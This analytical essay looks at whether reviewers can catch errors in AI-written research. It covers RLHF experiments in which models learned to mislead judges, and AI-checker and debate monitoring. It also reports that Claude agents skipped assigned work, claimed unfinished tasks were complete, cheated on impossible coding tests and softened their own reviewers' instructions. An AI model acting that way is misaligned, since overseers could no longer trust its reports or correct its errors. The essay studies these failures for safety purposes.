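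The two groups also disagree about the word "unintended". In their reply, Wen and colleagues described their study as a model organism, meaning a small, deliberately built example of a problem. They said the flaws in the reward were part of the design, but they hadn't prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception as such. They regard intention as a matter of degree. Chandna and colleagues think the set-up pushed the model so strongly towards persuasion that it belongs with the deliberate demonstrations that the 2024 paper had contrasted with its own experiment.

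For someone deciding how much to trust a research agent, how often developers train under similar conditions matters more than what the experimenters intended. On this question, the critics have the stronger case. The 2024 paper claimed to use "a standard RLHF pipeline", and readers believed it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small changes in reward can abruptly change a model's behaviour, treats the result as an illusion of progress inherent in standard RLHF. That reading is hard to sustain because the model rarely had access to the answer and the reward model never did.

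Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in deployed products. But those cases involved user feedback, which they distinguish from annotator feedback. Annotators judge outputs at a developer's request, and the developer can give them instructions, sources and more time. Users react to a product while trying to get something done, and may reward an answer because they like it. The critics object that the 2024 experiment reveals little about how strongly ordinary training on annotators' judgements pushes a model to mislead.

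The distinction between user feedback and paid annotation is useful but not always clear. The general reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena visitors, who bring their own questions, so it reflects something closer to user feedback than to paid annotation. Research could involve either kind. A specialist whom a lab pays to spend two days checking an agent's paper against its code is an annotator. A scientist who clicks "accept" on a draft because it supports her hypothesis is giving user feedback, and a developer who trained on such clicks would have more reason to worry than one who trained on the specialist's judgments.

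### A reviewer who cannot see the data

A reward model that can't see the story is an odd substitute for someone taking a three-minute quiz with the text on screen, but a fairly good one for a referee who gets a research paper without its data. The referee reads the claim, the argument and some numbers that the author says came from an experiment, and she can't check whether they did.

A referee knows what results are usual in her field, which gives her an advantage over the reward model. Such background knowledge is little help with the science fiction passages in QuALITY, because knowing a lot about the world won't reveal what a character did on an invented planet. But it may make a referee suspicious of a method reported to double the accuracy of every earlier one. It helps much less when the false claim is of a modest improvement.

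The shortened story has no counterpart in normal research. An agent that has run its own experiments has the results or can look them up in its files, so it can be right, whereas the QuALITY model usually had to guess and then defend the guess. An agent that writes up three weeks of work from its own summaries, without going back to the logs, may be an exception. The paper-writing model that Weng and colleagues trained, which ran no experiments, is closer to the original QuALITY set-up.

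When a judge reviews only the paper from a working research agent, the agent therefore has information that the judge lacks. Neither research group trained a model under that condition. The original experiment and the ablation withheld the information from both writer and judge, while the corrected run gave it to both.

Suppose that a model has read the whole story and can argue for either option, while the reward model can judge only how plausible the argument sounds. Training will push the model towards whichever option it can defend better. If the truth is easier to defend on 70 questions out of 100, a fully trained model will get those 70 right, even though nobody checked its answers against the story. It will get the other 30 wrong because the false answer sounds better. Accuracy can therefore rise under such a reward, while the remaining errors are ones that a reader without the evidence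 is likely to approve.

Khan and colleagues tested the same division of information without training the writer. In their "consultancy" condition, a model that had read the story argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, to a judge who hadn't read it. They made the model more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a preference model, also without the story, rated most persuasive. More persuasive consultants made a GPT-4-Turbo judge less accurate. In debates, where two models argued for opposite answers, greater persuasiveness made the judge more accurate. Human judges were right 78% of the time with one consultant and 88% with a debate, compared with 60% with no help. A paper by a single agent is more like the consultancy, so a second agent arguing against its conclusion might help the reviewer. But a research agent can switch to the true answer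 and a consultant couldn't, so the experiment is evidence about how well reviewers detect wrong conclusions, not about how often agents reach them.

This preserves the part of the 2024 finding that concerns the judge. If developers reward an agent for approval from reviewers who see only the paper, it earns the same reward for a true result as for an equally convincing false one, so training will favour whatever convinces. The false positive rate could well rise even if reviewers are diligent and unbiased. Paying them to concentrate harder would do little about this, while giving the reward model or the reviewers the underlying evidence would address it directly.

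It doesn't restore support for the finding that correctness did not change, because an agent with access to its own results can often earn approval by being right, as the corrected model did when its judge could also see the story. It also doesn't restore support for the rise of about 24 points on QuALITY, which came from a model that was mostly unable to answer. The 18-point rise on programming is a better guide, because the model could read most of the problems in full and the reward came from running the code. But that rise is based on only ten people's verdicts, and Wen and colleagues report no significance test for it.

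Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the human study since. A useful rerun would train a model that sees the full story against a reward model that doesn't, then ask people to judge the trained model's wrong answers both with and without the story. Until somebody does this, the case that paper-only approval would make a well-informed agent more misleading rests mostly on argument, with some support from the consultancy results.

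## Why errors in long research could be harder or easier to find

In May 2026, Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argued that reviewers will find errors harder to catch in AI-written research than in human research. Their argument concerns a plan in which AI agents carry out alignment research, people use the results to judge whether the next, more capable model is safe to release, and that model then helps to assess its own successor. Each release depends on an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming.

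Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents aren't sabotaging anything, but still expect convincing assessments with serious errors. This is because the work includes hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where people's approval is a poor guide to correctness. One such task is combining many uncertain results into a single probability. Another is deciding what a measurement means. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous model the chance to cause serious harm, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests, and must then judge how strongly a good score suggests that the model wouldn't cause such harm.

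People also get such judgements wrong without AI. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, despite having little evidence for it, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 work. Bowkis and colleagues therefore need to explain why AI-written research would be worse in this respect. They give five reasons, only one of which, optimization for approval, is the mechanism the 2024 experiment was meant to test.

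### Selection for approval

Suppose a developer trains an agent by rewarding it for papers that reviewers approve. Papers with errors that reviewers notice score badly, so training makes the habits that cause those errors less common. But training doesn't discourage habits that cause hidden errors, because a paper with a hidden error scores as well as a sound one. After many rounds, few visible errors are left and reviewers miss most of the errors that remain, even if the agent doesn't know which of its papers are wrong.

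So far, training has only improved the agent, which now makes fewer visible errors and no more hidden errors than before. Training does harm if the agent replaces visible errors with hidden ones rather than with sound work. A score based on approval rewards both replacements almost equally.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 papers are sound, 20 contain a visible error and 20 contain a hidden one. Reviewers approve every sound paper and catch 90% of the visible errors and 10% of the hidden ones. Training then removes 18 of the 20 visible errors. Those 18 papers either become sound or acquire a hidden error.

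| Invented case | Wrong papers, per 100 | False positive rate | Wrong papers approved | Share of approved papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 50% | 20 | 25% |
| Visible errors give way to sound work | 22 | 83% | 18.2 | 19% |
| Visible errors give way to hidden ones | 40 | 86% | 34.4 | 36% |

The false positive rate rises to nearly the same level in both cases, but the approved papers become more reliable in one and much less reliable in the other. Someone who measured only the false positive rate couldn't tell which had happened. The original 2024 result resembles the last row, and the corrected run by Chandna and colleagues looks more like the row above it, although that run's false positive rate is unknown.

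Which case is more likely probably depends on how hard it would be to produce a sound paper instead. An agent can easily fix a mislabelled axis. But if its experiment failed to support an interesting hypothesis, an honest paper can't report an exciting result, and careful wording may be the easiest way to get a good score. Consistent with this, Bowkis and colleagues cite reports that current agents cheat and oversell more as tasks get harder.

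The two cases also result from different kinds of training. Almost any training that improves an agent could remove the visible errors first. Pang and colleagues found this with questions about images, where training rewarded only correct answers. Turning visible errors into hidden ones usually requires training that pushes the agent, at least somewhat, to win evaluators' approval.

That pressure can come after training. *Automated Alignment Research, Abductively*, a proposal for generating alignment papers in bulk, sketches a process in which voters choose winners from a stream of papers, an annotator comments on the winners, and a committee approves the revised versions. The voters and the committee could be people or models. If they catch only the obvious errors, most of the errors in the approved papers will be hidden ones, even if the writing model was never trained on approval. The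 revisions could hide more errors, because an agent can answer a reviewer's complaint by changing the wording but not the analysis.

Human scientists also write for referees and funders, but Bowkis and colleagues claim that AI research will be optimized for approval to a greater extent. This is plausible if developers train agents on many thousands of judgements of research, far more feedback than a scientist gets from referees in a career. Without such training, the comparison is less clear, because an agent trained mainly on tasks with checkable answers may be under less pressure to please a referee than a postdoctoral researcher who needs a job.

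### Unfamiliar mistakes and shared mistakes

Reviewers of human research know roughly where to look for mistakes, partly because they have made many of the same ones themselves. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers therefore don't check for. The file name "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to a model that it is being tested, is an easy case. A harder case is a model recognizing who wrote a test from subtle clues in the text. The model might then realize it is being tested even if the file name is harmless, and a reviewer could read every line of the test without noticing the clues.

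This argument depends on agents working differently from people, not on their being trained for approval. A longer project makes the problem worse only by giving agents more chances to do something odd. The problem may also shrink with experience, because once somebody has seen a file name spoil a test, a lab can write a script to check every project for the same fault. Unfamiliar mistakes might be easier to spot because they look strange. Nobody seems to have argued this, but it is plausible for a result that no competent person would have produced, though not for clues that people can't perceive.

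Agents are also likely to repeat one another's mistakes. Copies of one model share their weights and training, so if five of them repeat an experiment and agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five unrelated laboratories. Bowkis and colleagues add two other sources of shared error: biases common to human reviewers, and assumptions and methods common to a whole line of research.

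Because of this overlap, a safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each offering evidence that a new model isn't scheming, all relying on the same theory of how models behave. As an invented example, suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, all ten would mislead about once in ten million times. But if the shared theory has a 10% chance of being false, and its failure would undermine every paper, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 10%. A referee could rightly approve each paper after finding that it states its assumption openly. The mistake comes later, when somebody counts the ten papers as independent evidence.

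The overlap can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training ("gradient hacking"), the conclusions of every paper that had set this possibility aside would fail at once. An agent could select a few key papers so that people had less to combine, but those people would then be relying on the agent's judgement of which papers matter. Once agents design the metrics on which other agents try to score well, a flaw in one metric will affect every later study that uses it.

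Agents can share mistakes without being trained on approval, although agents trained against the same reward model would inherit its biases. Human fields share assumptions too, as physicists once did about the aether. A lab could reduce the overlap by using models from several developers, but this would help somewhat less than it seems to, because those models learn from much of the same text. Shared mistakes are easy to correct, though. If every agent misreads the same kind of graph, a single change to their instructions might fix them all. Somebody still has to notice the problem, which is easier while people continue to examine the important results themselves.

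### More work than anyone can read

Agents can produce research quickly, which increases the total number of errors and pressures reviewers to hurry. Bowkis and colleagues are writing about a large body of papers, but the same thing can happen within one paper. Gureckis (2026), in *The cost of AI Over-Gloss*, describes human work that AI has polished beyond the historical norm. Authors used to consider whether an extra table or analysis was worth the effort, but now that adding one takes a few seconds, they find it hard to resist.

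Gureckis doesn't regard this as lazy or subtly wrong work. An additional analysis can help a reviewer, for example by contradicting the main result. But every addition takes time to check, and the effort needed to produce a table has probably fallen faster than the effort needed to verify it.

Polished writing is also a less useful sign of quality when AI helped produce it. iAfrica reports that, in a study of AI-assisted papers, complex language went with a higher chance of journal publication for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for papers written with it. The researchers concluded that authors often used complex AI-generated language to hide weaker work. If so, it didn't work very well, because journals were less likely to publish those papers.

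The same study estimated that AI use had raised output by between 23.7% and 46.2% in some groups of authors, which would mean a lot more reviewing. That estimate is doubtful because it dates an author's adoption of AI from the first paper that a detector flags, which is more likely to fall in a month when the author posts many papers. The months before that contain no flagged papers by definition, so they tend to have fewer papers overall. Output can therefore appear to rise even if AI has no effect on it.

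The argument from volume assumes only that papers are easy to produce and that competent reviewers are limited in number. A lab can avoid much of the problem by ignoring the papers it doesn't have time to read, but this wastes most of its agents' work. The pressure to rush becomes serious when a lab wants to use all the results, for example in a safety assessment that cites hundreds of them.

### Arguments that people cannot follow

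Some future results may rest on arguments that nobody can follow. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that these arguments might involve concepts foreign to people, or rules of thumb that an agent has learned from far more data than a person could read. A reviewer of such a paper couldn't find the errors even with unlimited time. This problem would arise however the agents were trained, and perhaps more often if developers didn't reward them for being understandable.

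Geoffrey Irving, one of the four authors, expects a related "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, according to the summary in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, an interview that Reed (2026) recorded in June for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Below that threshold, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes. Above it, models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. If he is right, even good evidence about how people review today's AI-written papers may not apply to papers by much more capable agents. That difference in capability could matter as much as the difference between a short program and a research paper.

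Irving is also a cofounder of Resolution, a new research organization that hopes to use mathematics to avoid part of the problem. Its announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, claims that theory offers better ways to filter for promising automated research, and that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". A computer can check a fully formal proof of any length, so a reviewer doesn't have to follow each step. But the check shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Somebody still has to decide whether those assumptions are true of a real model. That is another fuzzy task, though a much smaller one than evaluating a thousand experiments.

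A reviewer can also refuse to approve anything she can't follow. This protects her from being misled, but a lab with this policy would have to give up any work by its agents that people can't understand.

### Why long work might be easier to check

Nobody seems to have argued the opposite case at similar length. Parts of it appear in proposals for particular tools or methods, and other parts have no obvious advocate.

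The claims in a long paper have to agree with one another, which can make errors easier to find. If the methods section describes 1,200 test questions, the tables should add up to 1,200, every percentage should be possible with that many questions, and the graphs should match the tables. An agent that invents one number has to make it fit all the others, and a reviewer has many chances to notice if it doesn't. Evaluators in the 2024 experiment sometimes caught the untrained model's errors by noticing inconsistencies.

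However, that model stopped contradicting itself after RLHF, so training can remove this clue. Claims can also agree with each other and still be wrong if the error came early in the project. For example, if a script accidentally mixes test data into the training data, every table and graph will be wrong but consistent, because they all come from the same faulty run. Consistency checks should therefore catch invented or careless results more often than results from a badly designed experiment.

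Long projects also leave more for a reviewer to inspect. An agent's logs can record every analysis it abandoned, often in more detail than a person would write down, whereas a finished program doesn't show which alternatives its author tried. Bowkis and colleagues suggest review interfaces that require agents to point out their important decisions, so that a person doesn't have to read weeks of logs.

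An agent makes small judgements throughout a project, such as what to plot, which examples to exclude and which patterns are interesting enough to report. Most of them probably don't affect the conclusion. But an agent that doesn't realize it has made a bad decision may leave it off its list of decisions, and a reviewer who relies on the list won't see it. She can reduce this risk by also reading some parts of the logs that the agent didn't choose.

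Reviewers can rerun code as well, and agents make this much less work. A lab could have one agent repeat each experiment that another reports, with different random settings or new data. This should expose many invented numbers and results that depended on luck. Repeating an experiment helps less when it measures the wrong thing. Suppose one laboratory finds that nerve cells reabsorb a chemical in one millisecond, and another finds that they take ten. Both can repeat their measurements and get the same answers, because one of them has actually been timing how quickly the chemical drifts out of the gap between cells. To resolve the disagreement, someone has to question what the experiments measured.

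AI checkers can do some of this questioning. Leike (2026) reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's model Claude already audits models for misaligned behaviour and does most of the transcript reading for alignment research. Such a checker can read far more of the records than a person could. If it finds an error, it can point to where the error is, and a reviewer can often confirm it quickly.

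A report that the checker found nothing is much harder to confirm than a report of a specific error. The checker may have the same blind spot as the agent that wrote the paper, especially if both are copies of one model. It may also overlook omissions, such as a comparison the agent should have made. Checkers can therefore catch many more errors without giving a reviewer much reason to trust the papers that pass.

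Debate between two agents, with a person judging one disputed step, is meant to make errors in long research easier to find. Bowkis and colleagues think that debate and similar methods would help if each step were easier to judge than the whole. It is not known whether this is true of alignment research. Experts may disagree about some steps, such as how relevant an experiment on a small, specially trained model is to a new commercial one. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine judgments about the steps when their uncertainties overlap. Finding one false premise can settle a debate about a deductive argument, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that may all depend on the same assumption.

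The remaining cause for optimism is that developers have practical reasons not to reward an agent for approval of a whole project. If each project lasts two weeks, 50 successive rounds of training would take almost two years, however many projects ran at the same time. Specialists would also have to judge all the results, perhaps spending days on each. Rewards for tests that a program can pass in minutes take far less time and expert work.

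But developers can reward an agent for winning approval without waiting for whole projects. They can have a model score each write-up in seconds, as Weng and colleagues did, or reward shorter pieces of work such as plans, graphs and summaries. Persuasive habits from ordinary conversations could carry over too. Bowkis and colleagues point out that models write well partly because people are good at judging writing, so progress in writing doesn't show that models will improve on research judgements that people often get wrong. An agent's writing could therefore improve faster than its science, which would make its weak papers look stronger than they are, even if nobody had rewarded it for getting a whole project approved.

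### A paper with 200 claims

Checking whether a piece of work contains errors is a different task from finding the particular error that overturns its conclusion, and length affects the two very differently. Much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one task.

A hypothetical paper makes 200 claims, of which ten are wrong and one of those ten is decisive. A reviewer has time to check 20 claims, chosen at random. If she recognizes every error she checks, she has about a 66% chance of finding at least one, but only a 10% chance of finding the decisive one. If she has only a 30% chance of recognizing each error she checks, independently of the others, those chances fall to about 26% and 3%.

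In general, suppose that a paper has *N* claims, *k* of them wrong, and that a reviewer checks *n* and recognizes a share *r* of the errors she checks. Her chance of finding one particular error is *rn*/*N*. Her chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − *rn*/*N*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

The number of errors, *k*, appears only in the second formula. More errors give her more chances to discover that something is wrong, but they don't help her find the decisive one.

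If a reviewer checks the same share of claims in a longer paper, she can be much more likely to learn that the work is unreliable but no more likely to find the decisive error. Suppose that 5% of claims are wrong whatever the paper's length, and that she recognizes every error she checks. In a 40-claim paper with two errors, checking a tenth of the claims gives her a 19% chance of finding at least one error and a 10% chance of finding the decisive one. In a 200-claim paper with ten errors, checking a tenth gives her a 66% chance of finding at least one, but her chance of finding the decisive one is still 10%.

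This assumes she checks more claims as papers get longer. If she can check only 20, her chance of finding the decisive error falls from 50% in the 40-claim paper to 10% in the 200-claim paper and 1% in a project with 2,000 claims. Her chance of finding at least one error falls much less, from about 76% to 66% and then 64%.

So far, the example has treated each error as a separate test of the reviewer. Now suppose that all ten errors come from the same misconception. There is a 30% chance that she spots the misconception, in which case she recognizes every error she checks, and a 70% chance that she recognizes none.

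| Invented case | Finds at least one of ten errors | Finds the decisive error |
|---|---|---|
| Checks 20 claims, recognizes every error | 66% | 10% |
| Checks 20 claims, recognizes 30% of errors, each separately | 26% | 3% |
| Checks 20 claims, all errors share one blind spot | 20% | 3% |
| Checks all 200 claims, recognizes 30% of errors, each separately | 97% | 30% |
| Checks all 200 claims, all errors share one blind spot | 30% | 30% |

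The shared blind spot makes little difference when she checks only 20 claims but a large difference when she checks all 200, because extra effort can't make up for a misconception she shares. Adding reviewers with the same blind spot wouldn't help either. But if she finds one of the errors and works out where it came from, she can look for everything else that depends on it. In the third row, this could raise her chance of reaching the decisive error from 3% to as much as 20%, which is higher than when the errors were unrelated.

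A competent reviewer would start with the claims that support the main conclusion, rather than choosing claims at random. If there were only 20 such claims, she could check them all. This is the best reason to think that the example is too pessimistic. But she would need to know which claims matter, and the decisive error may be somewhere that looks unimportant, such as the rule for excluding failed runs. The error may also be a comparison that nobody made, which wouldn't appear in the list of claims.

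How she responds to an ordinary error also matters. If she rejected every paper in which she found one, she would eventually reject almost everything, because a project with 200 claims will nearly always contain some mistakes. If she asks for corrections and then approves the paper, she improves it but learns little about its conclusion. It would usually make more sense to check further, especially in parts of the work that the agent produced in the same way. Measured detection rates for planted errors can help replace the invented 30%, if those errors resemble the ones agents make.

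### Readers who expect errors

One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that they underestimate readers. People usually trust delegated work less than their own, and they would know that AI-written research contained errors even if they couldn't tell where. They would therefore give each result less weight, and millions of AI-written papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones would. On this view, the main loss is in usefulness, because a lab would get much less from its agents than the number of papers suggests, but it wouldn't become wildly overconfident.

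This seems right about how sensible readers treat a single paper. It also explains why two people could read the same body of AI-written evidence and still disagree. If the evidence is weak, both should stay close to what they believed before, and neither is necessarily making a mistake. Some overconfidence is also consistent with the reply, because people tend to accept weak evidence for what they already believe, which is a problem for a team that hopes to release a model.

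A large body of papers is harder to discount correctly than a single paper. Suppose a reader thinks an AI-written paper reporting that a model is safe is only twice as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is not. If she treats ten such papers as independent, they multiply the odds that the model is safe by 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, together they may justify little more than the doubling that a single paper would. In that case she would be far too confident, even though she was suitably sceptical about each paper.

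A reader also needs to know how much to discount what she reads. If she has seen many AI-written papers fail in use, she can learn this from experience, but if she never finds out which papers were wrong, she has to guess. Better tools could help readers who lack that experience. For instance, a lab might attach to each result a script that reruns it and a list of the datasets and assumptions it shares with other projects. At least one researcher has tried to build such an interface but hasn't yet found a version worth switching to.

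Readers of most research do eventually get this kind of feedback. Researchers trying to make models more capable can train a model, test it on a benchmark, change something and try again. In alignment research, the most important feedback would be the behaviour of a powerful model after its release, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could come too late to correct a mistake safely. John Wentworth, quoted in a discussion of *Anti-slop interventions*, describes a similar failure in which a lab adopts a solution that doesn't work, has its AI speed up its own improvement, and only afterwards finds out that the solution doesn't work.

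The lack of safe feedback matters less for the many alignment studies that are ordinary experiments, which other people can repeat on current models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that such tests carry little risk and that misbehaviour in these models is often easy to see. Leike expects automated researchers to emerge through many small improvements, which would let developers adjust their safeguards along the way. If each model differs only slightly from the last, mistakes may show up while they are still easy to fix. But somebody has to judge whether a method that worked on the last model will work on the next, and if Irving is right about the phase shift, that judgement will be least reliable when the models become most capable.

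## Agents that oversell long and hard-to-check work

The most detailed account of how agents behave on long tasks is *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026. In it, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on very hard projects, often with one agent planning the work and starting other agents to do it without supervision. In his experience, the models oversold their results, left out problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on larger tasks, on tasks unlike ordinary software engineering, and on tasks that a program can't easily check.

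This is roughly what we would expect from the short-task result, but it is one user's experience, and an unusual one. Greenblatt thinks his way of working makes the problem more common and more visible, and he expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary code to see much less of it. He also couldn't compare the agents with versions from before they were trained on approval. His account shows that commercial agents can behave this way on long projects, but not how often they do or which part of their training is responsible.

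### What the agents did

For a small research project, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" (a model that learns "A is B" often can't infer "B is A") and try some variations, working thoroughly and without help. It often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. These were usually the harder parts, where it was more likely to fail visibly.

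He also asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to make the program interruptible. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the agent said it had kept the old versions to preserve compatibility. A research paper with the same fault would describe a new method but report numbers that the old method produced, and a reviewer would have to read the code to find out.

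In other cases the agent mentioned a problem only when asked. One agent built a dataset of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away one intermediate answer. It showed Greenblatt a neatly formatted sample without comment. When he asked whether there were any issues, it named the flaw immediately. Another agent ran a script to set up new machines and saw error messages showing that the script had failed, but reported that the job was done.

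He saw outright cheating too, mainly from Opus 4.6. It cheated well over half the time on some kinds of very hard task, though he doesn't know how far that rate applies elsewhere. Cheating was more common when it was close to something legitimate. For instance, someone building an attack on a computer system may reasonably simulate one part while working on another, but the agents sometimes presented mostly simulated results as complete successes.

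Some of the write-ups mentioned the missing work in a limitations section, but worded it so that a reader couldn't tell the agent had skipped an assigned part. This could mislead a referee more than not mentioning the missing work at all, because admitting a limitation normally makes a paper look more honest.

Greenblatt tried to stop this with a checklist and a script that let an agent finish only after it had declared the checklist complete. Sometimes the agent declared it complete when it wasn't. A more elaborate setup, with separate reviewers and fresh agents to do the missing work, mostly solved the problem of unfinished tasks but made the work slower and more bloated.

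These examples mainly concern how often agents misreport their work, but Greenblatt also describes being misled himself. He had several agents compete for the best score on a task, then asked a model to merge their approaches and explain the differences. One approach got its high score by blatant cheating. The model didn't point this out until he asked, after he had wasted effort tuning the merged version. He says a close reading of the model's summary would have revealed the cheating, so a specialist who already distrusted these agents at first missed a problem he could have caught. His account can't provide a false positive rate, because it includes only the failures he eventually discovered.

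### Reviewers who believe the write-up

Greenblatt found that having a second AI review the work helped. When he told the reviewer to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions, it gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple cases. But on harder projects, the write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that an agent had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating the agent had used. Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating when he hadn't told them to look for it.

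Agents that started their own reviewers also sometimes weakened the review before it began, by writing instructions that led to a gentler assessment. If a reviewer complained about missing work, the agent might answer that the gap was a documented limitation, that the work could be left for future work, or that there was no time, although nobody had set a deadline. Reviewers often accepted these excuses.

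As a result, reviewers' ratings could be a surprisingly poor guide to actual progress. Runs that cheated and overstated their work accomplished less but looked better. Launching ten runs and keeping the one with the best review may therefore select for overselling, even without further training. Greenblatt thinks he saw more cheating when he used methods like this to apply more computing power to a task. Reviewers also seemed to him somewhat worse at judging a project if the system running it had already used periodic reviews to decide what to do next. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they fit the argument that selecting for approval removes visible errors and leaves hidden ones.

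It is unclear how far this applies to human reviewers. A person may be harder to fool than a model and can ask the author awkward questions. But people have less time to read code and logs, so they may rely more on the write-up. Greenblatt's reviewers failed in some cases even though they could inspect the underlying work, which is some evidence that access to the records is not enough.

### The replies from inside the industry

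In the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a reader who identified as a lab employee who sometimes calls current AIs "pretty aligned" agreed with most of the description. The employee had already seen such behaviour but now thought it was more common than before. They also suspected that Greenblatt's methods brought it out more reliably than most uses do, because he gives agents very difficult tasks and relies heavily on AI systems to criticize their own work.

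The employee objected that Greenblatt had left out the good news. A few years ago, many researchers thought that models this capable might scheme, pursue harmful goals across many situations, or work out how their training rewards them and act to get the reward. The employee saw no sign of this in current models, and thought they misrepresented their work out of simple learned habits rather than any plan. Such habits are easier to detect and measure. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, though he was less sure about some OpenAI models. The employee still did not consider current AIs aligned enough to automate alignment research.

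A habit can mislead a reviewer as effectively as a plan, so this disagreement affects what she can do about wrong work but not how often she approves it today. An agent that is following a habit will usually admit a problem when asked, as Greenblatt and the employee both observed, so a few direct questions should improve her detection rate with little effort. An agent that was deliberately hiding a problem would also lie in its answers. The employee acknowledged that early versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, taken steps to conceal mistakes, but believed the released version no longer did so.

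Asking a model to check its own work doesn't always expose problems, even when the model has no plan to deceive. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, used Claude to write a paper on particle theory. Eventually Claude found no more mistakes when he asked it to double-check. But it had dropped one source of uncertainty from a plot because that uncertainty seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to look smoother. Schwartz concluded that he would have to check every step himself.

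Other commenters gave mixed reports on whether newer models were improving. One user reported that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke something in his code and then claimed, almost always without checking, that the failing test had been failing all along. Another had heard from a supplier of training tasks, at least a month before Greenblatt's post, that Anthropic had issued new rules to prevent some of these behaviours. This commenter found that Opus 4.7, released days after the post, was better at finishing whole tasks. Anthropic also claims, in its announcement quoted in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, that the model finds ways to verify its outputs before reporting back.

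### Measured rates of cheating and false reports

Bowkis and colleagues cite two measurements of this kind of behaviour. Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed its task in 29% of samples. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an agent can cheat and say so, or fail without cheating and then lie about having finished.

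The coding test uses tasks that an honest agent can't complete. Anthropic measures how often the model tries to cheat the tests meant to check its work, both with and without an instruction not to cheat. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a blog post about the safety and capability report Anthropic published with the model, gives these rates.

| Claude model | No special instruction | Told not to cheat |
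|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |

The website AllThings.How reports the same two figures for Opus 4.7, alongside Anthropic's overall verdict that the model is "largely well-aligned and trustworthy". The figures can be consistent with that verdict because the test deliberately creates the conditions that most encourage cheating. The 45% figure therefore doesn't measure how much ordinary coding work involves cheating.

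The samples may also be small. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be if each came from 40 attempts. In that case the margin of error on 45% would be about 15 points either way, and the differences in the middle column could easily be chance. The gap between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 when both are told not to cheat is more convincing.

Instructions not to cheat don't always help, though. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, also gives results for impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its graphical interface. Mythos Preview cheated on 13.3% of these, or 3.8% when told not to. Opus 4.6 cheated on 24.0%, or 31.6% when told not to, so the instruction apparently didn't help.

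A long project gives an agent more chances to meet an impossible task. Suppose two steps in a three-week project can't be done as specified, perhaps because a dataset lacks a variable the plan needs. If an agent has a 45% chance of trying to cheat on each of these steps, independently of the other, the chance that it tries at least once is about 70%. If the chance per step is 12.5%, the overall chance is about 23%. The coding test doesn't measure whether anyone would notice the cheating, because Anthropic designed the tasks and knew that any apparent success had to be a cheat.

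Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, contains newer measurements. In about 3,200 automated investigations per model, a judge scored behaviours such as false claims of completion, important omissions, and failure to disclose bad or lazy work. Opus 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, or better, with large improvements on omissions and undisclosed lazy work. These scores are averages that combine frequency and severity, so they can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 29%.

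Anthropic also gave the models a small body of code and asked them to use it to analyse a dataset. Either the dataset contained a planted flaw, such as missing values, or the code mishandled the data, for example by turning broken measurements into zeros. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 found the problem in every case. This is encouraging for using AI to check a paper's data. It provides less evidence about Greenblatt's complaint, because the flaws were obvious and in somebody else's work, whereas his agents did not disclose flaws in their own.

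Opus 5 did worse at showing when it was unsure. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which it answered confidently while unsure. On a test of factual knowledge, it gave more correct answers than Opus 4.8 but also more wrong ones, because it declined to answer less often. A research agent with the same tendency could write better papers on average but give readers less warning about the weak parts.

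Greenblatt doubts that such reports reveal much about work like his. He found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 considerably worse than their system cards had led him to expect. His main technical reason is that agents misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their abilities. A new model may score better on last year's tasks because they have become easy for it, yet still oversell the harder projects that people now give it. Developers also work to improve the scores they publish, and may do so without improving all the behavior those scores are meant to represent.

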